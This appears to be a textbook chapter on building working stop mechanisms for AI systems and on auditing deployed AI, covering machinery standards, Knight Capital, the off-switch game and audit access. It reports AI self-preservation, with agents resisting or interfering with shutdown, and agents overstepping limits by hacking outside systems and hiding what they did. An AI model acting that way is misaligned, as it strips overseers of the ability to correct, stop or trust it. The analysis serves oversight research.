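Stop buttons come from factory machinery, where the rules for them are much more detailed than anything in ALTAI. The international standard *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) requires that a person be able to trigger an emergency stop with a single action, such as hitting a large button. The stop must work at all times and override everything else the machine is doing, without disabling other protections such as fire suppression. The machine must then stay stopped until a person deliberately resets the button, and the reset must not start the machine again.

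The designer must also ensure that people can decide to press the button without considering what will happen next. If a worker's sleeve gets caught in a roller, a colleague has no time to wonder whether a sudden halt will cause another accident. The designer has to settle that in advance, because the stop must not create additional hazards. Many AI systems would probably fail this requirement. A nurse who suspects that the hospital's software is ranking patients wrongly would have to consider many consequences before switching it off.

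ISO's standard treats the emergency stop as a backup, so a factory can't install one instead of the guards that keep hands away from a blade. The standard exempts machines for which an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk. ALTAI's question about a stop button has no such exemption, and its only qualifier is "when needed".

### Stopping and safe states

The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three ways of stopping a machine, called stop categories. *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a supplier's guide from The Motor Control Warehouse, explains them for factory owners. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once, and the machine coasts to a halt. A category 1 stop slows the machine under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also slows the machine under control but leaves the power on. According to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*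 (2024), designers of safety systems have to consider how the machine will stop and in which situations.

Cutting the power can be the most dangerous way to stop a machine. Some machine tools use an electromagnet to hold a piece of metal while it spins. If the stop button switched off the magnet along with the motor, the piece could fly across the workshop. ISO therefore notes that magnetic holders and brakes may have to keep running during an emergency stop. A robot arm holding an engine above somebody's head also needs something to keep the arm up.

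A safe state is a condition in which a halted system causes no unacceptable harm. A saw is in a safe state once its blade has stopped turning. A button cannot put an aeroplane in the air into a safe state, because the pilot has to land first. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, somebody has to work out what the safe state is for each system. The hurried handover to the driver in the SMIRK braking prototype shows how hard this can be.

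Software has rough equivalents of the three categories. An operator can kill a program instantly, let it finish its current step before shutting it down, or pause it with its memory and connections intact. Suppose a payment program has taken money out of one account but hasn't yet put it into another. If the program is badly designed and the operator kills it then, the money may end up in neither account. Letting it finish the transfer takes a second longer and avoids this problem, but doesn't help if the payment itself is a mistake.

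### What a working stop needs

A button is only one part of a working stop. To stop an AI system without leaving people worse off, an organisation needs all of the following:

- Someone notices the problem while stopping can still help.
- That person has the authority to stop the system, and won't be in trouble if it turns out to have been working properly.
- The control doesn't depend on the part that has failed. A "stop" command is useless if a frozen program has to carry it out.
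- Someone has defined the safe state in advance.
- A fallback service can take over the work.
- The organisation can find what the system has already done and undo it, as far as possible.

The table applies this list to a tool that decides benefit claims, a model that ranks patients in a hospital emergency department, and a software agent that carries out tasks using other companies' services.

| Need | Benefit-decision tool | Hospital triage model | Software agent |
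|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing in time | Staff watch refusal rates and appeals, over weeks | Nurses compare the ranking with the patient, within minutes | Automatic alerts and spending limits, within seconds |
| Authority | Manager on duty | Senior nurse on each shift | Person who set the task, and security staff |
| Independent control | Block on sending out decisions | Switch that removes the scores from every screen | Cancelling the agent's logins and payment card |
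| Safe state | No new automatic refusals, and existing payments continue | Nurses have reassessed everyone who is waiting | No new commitments, and a list of open ones |
| Fallback | Clerks who can decide claims | Triage by hand | Person with their own logins |
| Undoing | Reopening refusals and paying arrears | Treating patients whom the model ranked too low | Cancelling bookings and requesting refunds |

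The benefits agency can switch its tool off easily, but it may not have enough staff to do its work. Suppose the tool decides 1,000 claims a day and a clerk can decide 20, so the agency would need 50 clerks to keep up. If it has only 15 left, they can decide 300 claims a day, and the backlog grows by 700 every working day. Claimants who are waiting for rent money may be as badly off as those the tool wrongly refused.

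A partial stop could solve this. If the tool refuses a fifth of claims, the agency could let it go on approving claims and send the 200 refusals a day to the clerks, who have time for them. Some wrongful approvals would continue, so this works only if the fault mainly affects refusals. The tool must also be able to stop refusing claims while it goes on approving them, and the agency has to ask for that when it buys the tool. Even a partial stop can't undo all the earlier harm, because the agency can pay a claimant the missing money six months late but can't reverse an eviction.

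In the emergency department, there is much less time. A nurse on the night shift can't wait for the IT manager, so someone on every shift needs the authority to stop the model. If the model freezes, the screens may still show the last ranking, and staff could keep using it without realising that it omits everyone who has arrived since. The switch should therefore remove the old scores as well as stop new ones. Nurses then have to reassess the people in the waiting room, starting with those the model ranked least urgent, because mistakes about them are the most likely to have gone unnoticed. They can do this quickly only if they still practise triage without the model.

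The agent is the hardest of the three to stop cleanly. Suppose a company uses one to move its office. The agent has ended the old lease, paid a deposit to a removal firm and asked three landlords for contracts when somebody notices that it has misread the budget. Shutting down the agent doesn't undo any of these actions. The removal firm will still come, and the company may have no office to move into.

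Telling the agent to stop is also a weak control, because the agent has to receive the message and act on it. Disabling the agent's logins and payment card is more reliable, because it works even if the agent is malfunctioning or has started other programs that use the same accounts. But those logins may be the quickest way to cancel the vans, so a person needs separate access to the same services, as well as a list of what the agent has agreed to, stored where the agent can't alter it.

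The company could make stopping easier by reordering the work. If the agent collects the new contracts first and ends the old lease last, with a person's approval, someone can stop it at almost any point without much damage. The approval checkpoints in Singapore's framework for agents also help with this, because the steps just before a checkpoint are good places to stop.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

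Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, one of its computer systems began sending unintended trading orders, and the firm took about 45 minutes to stop it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's financial markets, described the incident in an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

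According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the fault was in a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The router still contained an old function that Knight had last used in 2003. The function originally had a counter that stopped it when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't test whether the old function still worked.

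In late July 2012 Knight installed new software on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. The new software reused a setting that used to switch on the old function. When orders with that setting reached the missed server, they activated the old function, which had no counter and kept sending orders. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had mistakenly sold $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

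Knight had chances to notice the fault. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the old function. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block orders. The monitoring program didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

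Knight also had no procedure for halting the router. Its technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, but this made things worse because those servers then began running the old function too. It is a common temptation to repair a valuable system instead of stopping it, because a repair might keep the service running. The SEC concluded that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

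Disconnecting would have been fairly safe, because it would have delayed some customers' orders rather than a patient's treatment. But it wouldn't have reversed the trades already made. When the router stopped, Knight still had billions of dollars in unwanted positions, and its losses came from those.

Knight had also reviewed its controls before the accident and concluded that they met the SEC's rule. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Staff later disagreed about whether some of the firm's review procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed. An organisation answering ALTAI's stop question could likewise evaluate its stop button or only confirm that it has one, which takes much less work.

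Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under the market access rule. The trading loss was much larger than the fine, so the risk of such a loss already gave Knight a far stronger financial reason to install a working stop than the regulator did. An organisation whose system harms other people, such as benefit claimants, may not have that reason.

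### Kill switches in trading law

The EU requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality". Under Article 12 of Regulation 2017/589, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it uses. It must also be able to identify which algorithm, trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order. That would have helped Knight's staff, because the account they were watching mixed positions from several sources and they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

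This duty is more exact than the AI Act's "'stop' button or a similar procedure". An inspector can ask a firm to show that it can cancel every order, or only those from one algorithm. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017), its answer to a question about the rule, that a firm doesn't need one piece of software connecting all its systems. The firm can combine switches with procedures, but a single decision must be enough to immediately withdraw all its orders or any part of them. ESMA also recommends gradual steps where a firm has one central button, because a sudden withdrawal could itself disturb the market.

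A firm's own control may fail along with the rest of its systems, so a companion regulation, the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), gave trading venues a kill function too. A venue has to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks and is technically unable to delete them itself, or if the order book contains erroneous duplicates. It can also reverse completed trades if its own systems malfunction. Few AI systems have an equivalent outside switch, although a bank that can block an agent's payment card comes close.

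The kill functionality would probably have helped Knight less than its name suggests. It covers only orders that haven't yet led to a trade, and the exchanges were executing Knight's orders very quickly. Cancelling the remaining orders would have achieved little unless Knight also stopped the router from sending more. Someone would still have had to notice the problem by connecting the e-mails, the growing account and the router.

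### When a system has a reason to avoid shutdown

Knight's router did nothing to keep itself running, but a system that pursues a goal might. Suppose an agent compares possible actions and takes whichever is most likely to complete its task. It can't complete the task if it is switched off, or, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The agent may therefore choose actions that prevent a shutdown, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself.

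Russell was one of four researchers who studied the problem with a simple model. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that is considering an action. The action has some value *U* to a human, which is negative if the action would do harm. The robot's goal is to produce as much value as possible for the human, but it is unsure what *U* is. It has three options:

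- It can act without asking, which yields *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which yields *U*, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. On average, acting without asking yields

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

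If the human always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad. Deferring to her therefore yields

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, because the human uses it only when the action would have done harm. The gain of 4 equals the expected harm she prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human is perfectly rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

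Real people make mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring now yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−10) × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

Deferring yields more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. If the human errs 30% of the time, for example, deferring yields 3. If she errs more than 40% of the time, the robot produces more value for her by ignoring her.

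The 40% limit equals the robot's own chance of being wrong. The two always match when good and bad outcomes are equally large, so a robot that is right 95% of the time gains from deferring to a person only if that person errs less than 5% of the time. The loan officer's problem is the same, except that in the game the system itself can act on the calculation.

The limit on human error is higher when mistakes are very harmful. If an action has a 95% chance of being worth +10 and a 5% chance of being worth −100, acting without asking has an expected value of 4.5. Deferring is better if the human errs less than about 34% of the time. A robot that takes serious harm into account therefore has a reason to defer even to fairly unreliable people.

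Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

Δ = *σ*² × E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*)

Here *π*(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action of value *U*, and *π*′ is how steeply that probability rises with *U*. *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first part of the formula is large when the robot is unsure and the human's choices depend strongly on how good the action is. The second part is the loss from interruptions unrelated to the action's value, such as those caused by a lightning strike. If the human pressed the switch at random, only this loss would remain, and the robot would have no reason to wait for her.

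### Objections to the off-switch game

The model gives designers a reason to build systems that are unsure of their goals, but a robot that has no idea what its owner wants will keep proposing useless actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that, beyond a certain point, extra uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to defer but reduces the value it produces. The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from, which is a concern for agents that can do almost anything on a computer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a fine balance, in which the robot must be unsure enough to accept correction but sure enough to be useful.

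A system's uncertainty can also disappear as it learns what people want. The advantage of deferring to them then shrinks towards zero, and can become negative if they sometimes err. This is dangerous only if the system is overconfident, because it would then resist correction when it was wrong.

Resisting shutdown is sometimes best for the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. The example supports restricting who can press the button, but it doesn't show that the car should decide for itself whose judgement to ignore, because an adult could still operate the switch remotely.

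In the model, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information about *U*, and the robot makes only one choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might have an incentive to disable its switch, learn more, and then decide whether to act. For example, a robot with access to the human's e-mails might be able to learn about *U* from them.

Even a perfectly rational human may not be enough to ensure that a system can be stopped if each knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) illustrates this with an assistant that helps someone delete files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code works on. Both versions are equally likely, as are both kinds of code.

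Deferring can fail here, as an example with invented payoffs shows. Matching code is worth 3, old code on the new system does slight damage (−1), and new code on the old system does serious damage (−5). If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which yields 0.5 on average. If the assistant instead runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the human can infer from the question that the code is new, and the average rises to 1.25. Both sides want the same outcome, so both do better when the assistant sometimes acts without asking her.

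The assistant could also tell her which version the code is for. She would then decide correctly every time, for an average of 1.5, and no one would need to be bypassed. So the example partly supports giving the person at the switch better information. That is easy with two versions of an operating system, but much harder when an agent has read thousands of pages that the person hasn't.

The game differs most from real AI in starting with a robot whose goal is to serve the human. Developers train today's models on large amounts of text and feedback, and they can't simply write in that goal or set the right level of uncertainty. In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

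### Microsoft's draft rule on shutdown

A company can instead try to train its models to accept shutdown as a fixed rule. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the draft code that Microsoft released on September 14, 2026 would require its AI never to resist correction or shutdown. The AI would also have to communicate in ways people can understand and count any violation of the code as a failure, even if it completed its task. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page document should guide model development in 2027 and beyond.

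Under such a rule, a model would stop even for a person who is mistaken. This sometimes loses value in the off-switch game, but the rule doesn't depend on the model's own estimate of how often people err, which could be wrong or come from flawed training. The rule seems clearly better where stopping does little harm, as it would have at Knight. The organisation still has to provide a safe state and decide who may use the switch where stopping is dangerous, as in the emergency department.

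The draft code describes how Microsoft wants its models to behave. Microsoft invited public comments for six weeks, after which, according to its AI chief Mustafa Suleyman, it would use the code to train its models. A model may not behave as the code describes even after this training, so Microsoft's engineers will need a way to stop the models without their cooperation, such as cutting off their access to computers and accounts.

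They will also need to notice when to use it, because even a model that always accepts shutdown keeps running until somebody sees a reason to stop it. Suleyman called for AI companies to coordinate after an incident in July 2026, in which about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. BNN Bloomberg reports that the agents at times tried to hide what they had done.

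## What does an auditor need to audit a deployed system, and what stands in the way?

An auditor needs criteria to judge a system by, records of what it has done, access to the system and the people who run it, and enough independence to publish a bad result. With these, an auditor can compare 10,000 loan decisions and find unfairness that a loan officer, who sees one application at a time, would miss.

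### An audit in five stages

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues set out a detailed procedure for auditing an AI product from inside the company. It has five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. They borrowed much of it from aerospace, medicine and finance, where auditors have long worked from detailed records. They illustrate the procedure with two invented products, a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles and a tool that screens for child abuse.

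During scoping, before doing much with the software itself, the auditors establish what the product is for, which principles it has to meet and whom it could harm. A wrong answer from the screening tool could break up a family or leave a child in danger, whereas the worst outcome for the photo booth seems to be a disappointed customer. Raji and colleagues want people from marginalised groups to take part, because developers may not notice their own assumptions.

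In mapping, the auditors find out who built each part of the product, interview those people, and start a list of ways the product could fail. The interviews matter because two teams can each make a sensible decision and still cause a problem together. At this stage the auditors would realise that the photo booth may not work for some autistic people, or for people whose culture expects a serious face in photographs.

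The auditors then collect documents, including a model card and a datasheet. The model card describes what a model is for and how well it works for different groups, and the datasheet describes where the data came from. About 78% of the faces in the photo booth's dataset belong to people aged 45 or younger, so the auditors would know to test it on older customers. If a document doesn't exist, the auditors can make the team write it, or they can reconstruct it themselves.

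Most of the testing happens only at this stage. The auditors try to make the product fail in the ways they have listed, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the principles and agree with the engineers on fixes. The photo booth might need more varied training photos and a screen that asks customers for permission. The company might delay or cancel the screening tool. Finally, the auditors write a summary report and file all the documents so that somebody can later reconstruct the important decisions.

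Raji and colleagues designed this procedure for products that haven't launched yet. An auditor of a deployed system can follow the same stages but also has real decisions to examine. At a bank, scoping would include checking whether branches use the loan model only for the kinds of loan its developers intended. Mapping would include interviews with loan officers. For testing, the auditor could run old applications through the model again and check whether its outputs match the logs.

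The procedure doesn't specify which systems should be audited or how well a system must perform to pass. Because both products are fictional, they can't show how many problems the procedure would catch at a real company.

### What outsiders add

Internal auditors can usually see everything, but they work for the company they are judging. Raji and colleagues warn that internal audits could turn into reputation management. An outside auditor has less to lose by reporting a fault and can tell the public about it.

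In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photo. According to Verma and colleagues, IBM's program was wrong for about 35% of dark-skinned women but only 1% of light-skinned men. IBM then released more diverse training data and improved its program, and other companies reported upgrades.

Buolamwini and Gebru didn't need the companies' cooperation, because anyone could submit photos to the programs. But outsiders who rely on public access can test a product only after its launch, when its errors may already have harmed someone. They also have trouble finding out what caused a fault, because they can't see the training data or earlier versions of the model.

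### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes how auditors' conclusions depend on their access to the system. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. This can prove that a system has a fault, as with IBM's program, but not that it has none, because nobody can try every input.

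Black-box access also prevents the auditor from examining parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the auditor can't tell whether the model has learned to refuse or a filter is blocking its answer. If it is the filter, somebody who finds a way around it could get the answer. A company that knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

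With white-box access, the auditor can read and change the numbers that make up the model. They can calculate which small change to an input pushes the output furthest in the wrong direction, instead of guessing which inputs might cause a failure. They can also train the model a little more to see whether a harmful ability the developer tried to remove comes back.

An auditor can also study the model's internal representations. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' political views. An auditor who can only query the chatbot has to collect conversations and look for signs of pandering. But if no analysis of the model's internal state can reveal whether the user is liberal or conservative, the auditor has much stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't adapt its answers to the user's politics.

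With white-box access, an auditor can make stronger claims about how badly a system could behave. The auditor still can't prove that a large model is safe, because methods for interpreting models are imperfect and nobody can yet analyse a large one thoroughly.

To explain a fault and say who is responsible for it, an auditor needs what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which covers documents, code, training data, the company's own test results and help from its staff. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. An auditor examining a bank's loan model might discover that it was trained on data from a year when the bank refused almost every self-employed applicant. Internal test reports could also show whether the bank knew about a fault and launched the model anyway.

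An auditor who has only documents knows how the bank meant its model to work, which may not be how it works. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) therefore treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because the system's responses to the auditor's queries show how it actually behaves. It also points out that this access carries less risk for the company than stronger forms.

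While lobbying the EU on the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code, because a trained model's behaviour depends heavily on its data and learned weights, but that is a reason to show auditors both of these as well as the code.

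Auditors rarely get this much access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that in December 2025 most outside evaluators of the leading AI models had the same access as ordinary users. It proposes four levels of assurance to show readers how much to rely on an audit. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and level 2 requires more confidential information and relies less on the company's own statements. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

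### How many tests are enough?

Suppose an auditor submits applications to a loan model and finds no failures. The auditor wants to be 95% confident that the model fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

For *p* = 0.0001, this chance must be no more than 5%:

0.9999^*n* ≤ 0.05

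*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

The auditor therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a single failure. A model that fails in at least 1 in 10,000 cases would pass all of them at most one time in 20. For small failure rates, dividing 3 by the rate gives almost the same number of tests. The table also shows how long a bank that receives 1,000 real applications a month would take to receive that many.

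| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Time to receive as many applications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 9 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2.5 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 250 years |

A test that allows one failure needs about 47,400 applications to support the same claim. The people checking the answers also have to recognise failures, and if they notice only 60% of them, the auditor needs about 50,000 applications with no reported failures.

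The tests also have to be independent. An auditor could take 300 applications and make 100 copies of each with a different name or postcode. But if the model treats all copies of an application alike, those 30,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 300 independent ones, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100.

Finally, the result applies only to ordinary use, because the auditor drew the tests from ordinary applications. A fraudster needs to find only one input that fools the model, and random tests would probably miss it. The auditor should therefore also search for such inputs deliberately, preferably with white-box access.

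### Records that are missing or hard to search

In 2019, Buenos Aires connected its street cameras to a system for recognising fugitives. Verma and colleagues report that a lawsuit later revealed searches for nearly 15,000 people who were not fugitives, and at least 140 wrongful stops or arrests. One person spent six days in jail because of a clerical error. A court declared the system unconstitutional in 2022. The system lacked proper logs and accuracy records, so an auditor would have struggled to find out how often it was wrong.

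An auditor needs records of the system's inputs and outputs, the model version and what the person in charge did, starting on the first day of deployment. The AI Act's logging duty covers some of these records. But even with excellent logs, a company may be unable to find the information in them.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's Claude models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July 2026. The search had missed some transcripts, which Anthropic noticed only in August, while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

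Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found no other incidents as serious as the four already known. It did find those four again, which is some evidence that it works. Other auditors could test their searches the same way, or hide a few invented incidents in the logs, much as a bank can plant errors to test a loan officer. A search may still miss kinds of incident that nobody has thought of.

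### Suppliers and trade secrets

An organisation can't give an auditor information it doesn't have. The lender in the SCHUFA case didn't know how the agency had calculated the applicant's score. If a supermarket chain buys recruitment software from a firm that built it on another company's language model, the chain may need information that only the model's developer has. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders usually can't see the data used to train such models.

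The best time to solve this is before the purchase, when the supplier still wants the sale. The chain could require a model card, notice of every update and a right of access for its auditor, as Canada's government does when it buys software. A small customer may lack the bargaining power for this, but it can still have an auditor test the program on its own job applications and choose another supplier if the results are bad.

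Suppliers often refuse access to protect trade secrets. Northpointe, which developed the COMPAS tool for predicting reoffending, kept its formula secret, so ProPublica's journalists had to work from the tool's results. They found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk at about twice the rate for white defendants. Northpointe disputed that this was bias. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, but warned they shouldn't base a decision on it alone.

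Casper and colleagues describe several ways to give auditors access without revealing company secrets. Auditors can work in a secure room at the company, as nuclear inspectors do at power plants, and sign confidentiality agreements. They can also write their tests using a mock version of the model and data, and the company then runs those tests on the real ones. This would also help protect privacy, because a bank's auditor could receive totals, such as refusal rates, without seeing anyone's application.

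These arrangements have drawbacks. A company that runs the tests itself could alter the results, so the auditor needs some way to verify the results. Researchers are still working out how to make remote access both flexible and secure, because some kinds of information would let an auditor reconstruct the model. However, Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, since competitors regularly try to hire employees.

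### When nobody knows who belongs to which group

To find out whether a system discriminates, an auditor usually has to know which groups the people it assessed belong to. But many organisations don't record ethnicity, religion or disability, often to protect people's privacy.

Between 2012 and 2023 DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used a simple algorithm to help decide whose grant to check. Verma and colleagues report that the algorithm used only the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' home. Together, these seemingly neutral factors led the agency to discriminate indirectly against students with a non-European migration background. Outside auditors established this after DUO gave them data and documents. The government apologised in 2024 and announced 61 million euros in compensation for more than 10,000 students.

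An auditor could not have found this by sending in pairs of invented students who differed only in name, because the algorithm didn't use names. Paired tests are good at detecting direct discrimination, such as a recruitment program that prefers men's names, and they require no personal data. To detect indirect discrimination, the auditor needs information about real people. A good solution would be for a statistics office that already holds this information to match it with the organisation's records and give the auditor only the totals for each group.

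An auditor needs to know who belongs to each group, because the overall failure rate can hide failures concentrated in one of them. If a group makes up 1% of a bank's applicants, and the model fails 1 in 100 of them and nobody else, its overall failure rate would be only 1 in 10,000, which would look excellent.

DUO's algorithm was also much simpler than most AI, and it still ran for 11 years. Its simplicity made the audit easier, but somebody had to suspect a problem and ask for an audit.

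### No agreed criteria

An auditor who has all the data still needs a standard to judge it by. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) reviews the literature for ways to measure each of the EU's seven requirements. It finds well-developed measures for fairness but mostly starting points for the other six, which include human oversight and accountability.

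Even for fairness, auditors can choose between measures that give conflicting results. Suppose a tool like COMPAS assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups. In group A, 500 people reoffend, and the tool labels 500 people high-risk, of whom 300 reoffend. In group B, 250 people reoffend, and the tool labels 200 people high-risk, of whom 120 reoffend. In both groups, 60% of the people labelled high-risk reoffend, so the tool is fair by that measure. But among people who don't reoffend, it labels 40% high-risk in group A and only about 11% in group B.

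In each group, 60% of the people labelled high-risk reoffend, so the label is equally reliable in both. But among people who don't reoffend, the tool wrongly labels 40% of group A (200 of 500) and about 11% of group B (80 of 750). Two honest auditors could therefore disagree about whether the tool is fair.

Standards may eventually settle some of these choices. Until then, the auditor should choose the measure and the pass mark before seeing any results, and publish the reasons. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should be free to set their own criteria, because a company that sets them can choose ones it knows it will meet. For COMPAS, there is a good case for looking at people who don't reoffend, since a wrong label harms them most.

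### Auditors who depend on the company

Companies often pay for their own audits, so an auditor who reports too many faults may lose a client. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their income from a few large clients. Verma and colleagues also warn that a firm that advises a company and then audits it may end up judging its own advice.

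An unpaid auditor can still depend on the company it audits. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic provided the access and some of the information. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR discloses all this at the top of the page, which lets readers judge the arrangement. A company that dislikes an evaluator's findings could still refuse to work with that evaluator again.

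Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry, and work on standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want policymakers to set up a non-profit body to supervise auditors under government-approved standards, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. A stronger remedy would be for a regulator to choose the auditor and pay them from a fee that all companies share. The company would then have little means of rewarding or pressuring the auditor, though the regulator would need enough expertise to choose well.

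### Why an update weakens the result

An audit describes the version of a system the auditor examined. METR's findings about Mythos 5.2 date from September 23, about seven weeks before METR published them, and concern a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". Brundage and colleagues write that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them, and that some findings can become misleading within days or weeks.

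Suppose a loan model passes all 30,000 tests, and the bank then installs an update that changes the model's answer in 1% of cases. Every changed answer could be wrong, so without new tests the auditor can say only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100, a bound a hundred times weaker than before.

The auditor doesn't have to start again. They can run the same 30,000 applications through the new version and check only the roughly 300 answers that changed, because somebody has already checked the other 29,700 or so. If none of the changed answers is wrong, the new version has passed 30,000 tests too. The auditor must keep the applications secret, because the bank could otherwise adjust the update to pass them. The method is much less useful for a language model, which may word every answer differently after an update.

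Some systems change without an update, which can make an audit out of date within a day. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations with Twitter users, began posting racist messages within 24 hours of its launch in 2016. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to state the conditions they apply to and to expire when those conditions change. They would combine occasional thorough audits with automatic monitoring and a new review after each major change or serious incident.

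### Tools, skills and legal protection

Verma and colleagues sort the challenges of auditing AI into four kinds: technical, organisational, methodological and regulatory. Systems that change over time are a technical challenge, and missing logs and secretive companies are organisational ones. The lack of agreed criteria is mainly methodological, and weak rules on auditors' independence are regulatory. Some obstacles in their review would remain even with better records and access.

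One obstacle is technical, because even with full access an auditor may be unable to explain why a bank's complex model refused a particular applicant. The bank can avoid this by choosing a simpler model, if one is accurate enough. Otherwise the auditor has to judge the pattern of decisions rather than the reason for each one.

Another obstacle is a shortage of suitable tools and people. Verma and colleagues cite a study in which Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 auditors and found that many tools exist but don't do enough to help hold companies to account. An auditor may also need to understand statistics, software, law and how the business works. Few people understand all four, so a team of specialists is usually a better choice.

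Outside auditors who test a product without permission may also risk a lawsuit, and Verma and colleagues find that the law offers them too little protection. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices. Companies can also invite outsiders to test their systems. After users noticed that Twitter's photo-cropping program seemed to prefer white faces, Twitter published the code and ran a contest to find biases in it. Outsiders and Twitter's own team confirmed the problem, and the company stopped using the program for most images.

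### Models with too many uses to list

Raji and colleagues' procedure starts with a product's intended use. This works for a photo booth, but a general-purpose language model can draft a refusal letter, summarise a patient's notes or write software, and its developer can't list everything that customers will do with it. It is also unclear what 30,000 tests of such a model should contain, because a random sample of one bank's requests would provide little evidence of how the model behaves in a hospital.

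One solution is to divide the work between an auditor at the developer, who tests the model for dangerous abilities and examines the company's safeguards, and an auditor at the bank, who tests how the bank uses the model. Brundage and colleagues want the developer's auditor to look at the whole company, because a model can cause harm even if only the developer's own staff use it. If each auditor assumes that the other has checked something, it may go unchecked, so they need to share their reports.

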